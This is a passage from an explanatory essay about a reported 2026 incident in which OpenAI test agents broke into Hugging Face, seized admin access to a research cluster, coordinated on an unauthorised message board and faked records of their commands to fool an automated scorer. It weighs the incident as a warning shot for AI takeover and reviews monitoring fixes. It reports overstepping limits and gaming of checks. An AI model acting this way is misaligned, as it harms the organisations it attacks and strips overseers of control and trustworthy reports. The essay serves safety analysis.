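| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI's monitors of the agents' reasoning weren't running on these tests |
| 13–19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led staff to the agents, and they began stopping the tests |

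OpenAI traced part of the problem to a training run that contributed to the research model, in which agents increasingly probed for hidden files and communicated without permission. Training rewarded the probing, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in this way later. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

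After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires that any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol have its reasoning monitored whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

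### How well it fits Barak's prediction

The events between May and July support Barak's main claim. The models had an unwanted tendency that grew during training, and they acted on it openly. In about two months, the consequences grew from a few notes on a server to a break-in at another company, and people survived and learned from all of them. Daniel Kokotajlo had asked Barak for examples of failures similar enough to the first unrecoverable one to help people prevent it. He didn't expect to see an AI take over its company's data centre and get caught. Control of one research cluster is much less than that, and the agents weren't plotting against OpenAI, but it is closer to such a takeover than Kokotajlo's view would suggest.

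Barak's fear that people would miss their chances to act also looks justified. OpenAI had at least three before the attack on Hugging Face, and on 27 June staff knew about the message board but let the test continue. After setting up the new board, the agents worked for eleven days before an alert exposed them. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But the company improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so catching the same behaviour again is an easier test than catching something new.

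We can learn much less from the incident about an AI that could take over. These agents were trying to get a passing score before their runs ended, so they had little reason to be patient. In the percentage-point model, they would be AIs with a very low threshold. Their behaviour shows that impatient AIs give warnings, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny. But we can't tell from it whether any AIs are patient, because a patient one would have done nothing that anybody noticed.

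The agents also didn't make much effort to hide from people. They did research ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records Wijk and colleagues examined contained commands the agents had faked. The fakes the researchers found were small and obvious tests, and in the cases they saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer. The agents didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, which investigators could later read. In Greenblatt's terms, they behaved like schemers below X, but nobody knows whether they would have been above X if they had tried to deceive people.

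The investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to its weights. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could test the model in new situations to see whether it would do anything worse. There were about 1,300 records to read, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

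One of the investigators later wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. This is only an impression, but the reason behind it is more persuasive. These agents could easily have tried harder to hide from people if their aims had required it. A later group might do so, and the investigator therefore isn't sure there will be another warning this clear.

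It is also uncertain whether OpenAI's changes deal with the cause. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computer systems during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get. This is a large improvement, but the same model behaving better in a different setting doesn't show that its aims have changed. OpenAI also tries to avoid training models on their written reasoning. This partly addresses the worry about training away the warning, because a model that cheats then has less reason to stop writing about it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to examine whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the causes of such behaviour. METR thinks a full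 investigation could take weeks or months.

### Being ready for a warning

Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out warning shots, but they think a warning helps only people who are prepared to use it. Their example of a useful one is the fire that killed the three crew of Apollo 1 in January 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe and tell that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. Of the next seven spacecraft NASA sent to land on the moon, six landed. The engineers could learn from the fire because they already had a nearly working rocket. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies retrain a misbehaving model without finding out exactly what went wrong, and compare them to the alchemists who didn't know that mercury was poisoning them.

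OpenAI did better than that in August 2026. It reconstructed the events, identified behaviour that training had rewarded and let outsiders read more than a thousand records. But it couldn't explain what inside the model led an agent to join a break-in it had recognised as unauthorised. Unlike NASA's engineers, who could replace the wiring, OpenAI has to train the model again and see whether the behaviour returns.

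People may also learn the wrong lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies then arguing that they must hurry to build a better AI for defence. They also point out that Covid didn't lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although many experts thought a laboratory leak might have caused the pandemic. The easiest lesson to draw from the attack on Hugging Face, and a correct one, is that OpenAI needed a better barrier between its agents and the internet. But researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, says the attack was clear evidence that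 society doesn't know how to build such agents "fully safely".

A participant in the discussion of Barak's post had asked him for the least worrying event that he expected to lead to a pause in development. The attack on Hugging Face led one company to pause part of its work. By 1 December OpenAI nevertheless had GPT-6.2 Astra, which had beaten the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including ones that anybody can download, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Its new rules don't apply to those companies, so their staff could still look into an alert and let the test continue, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June.
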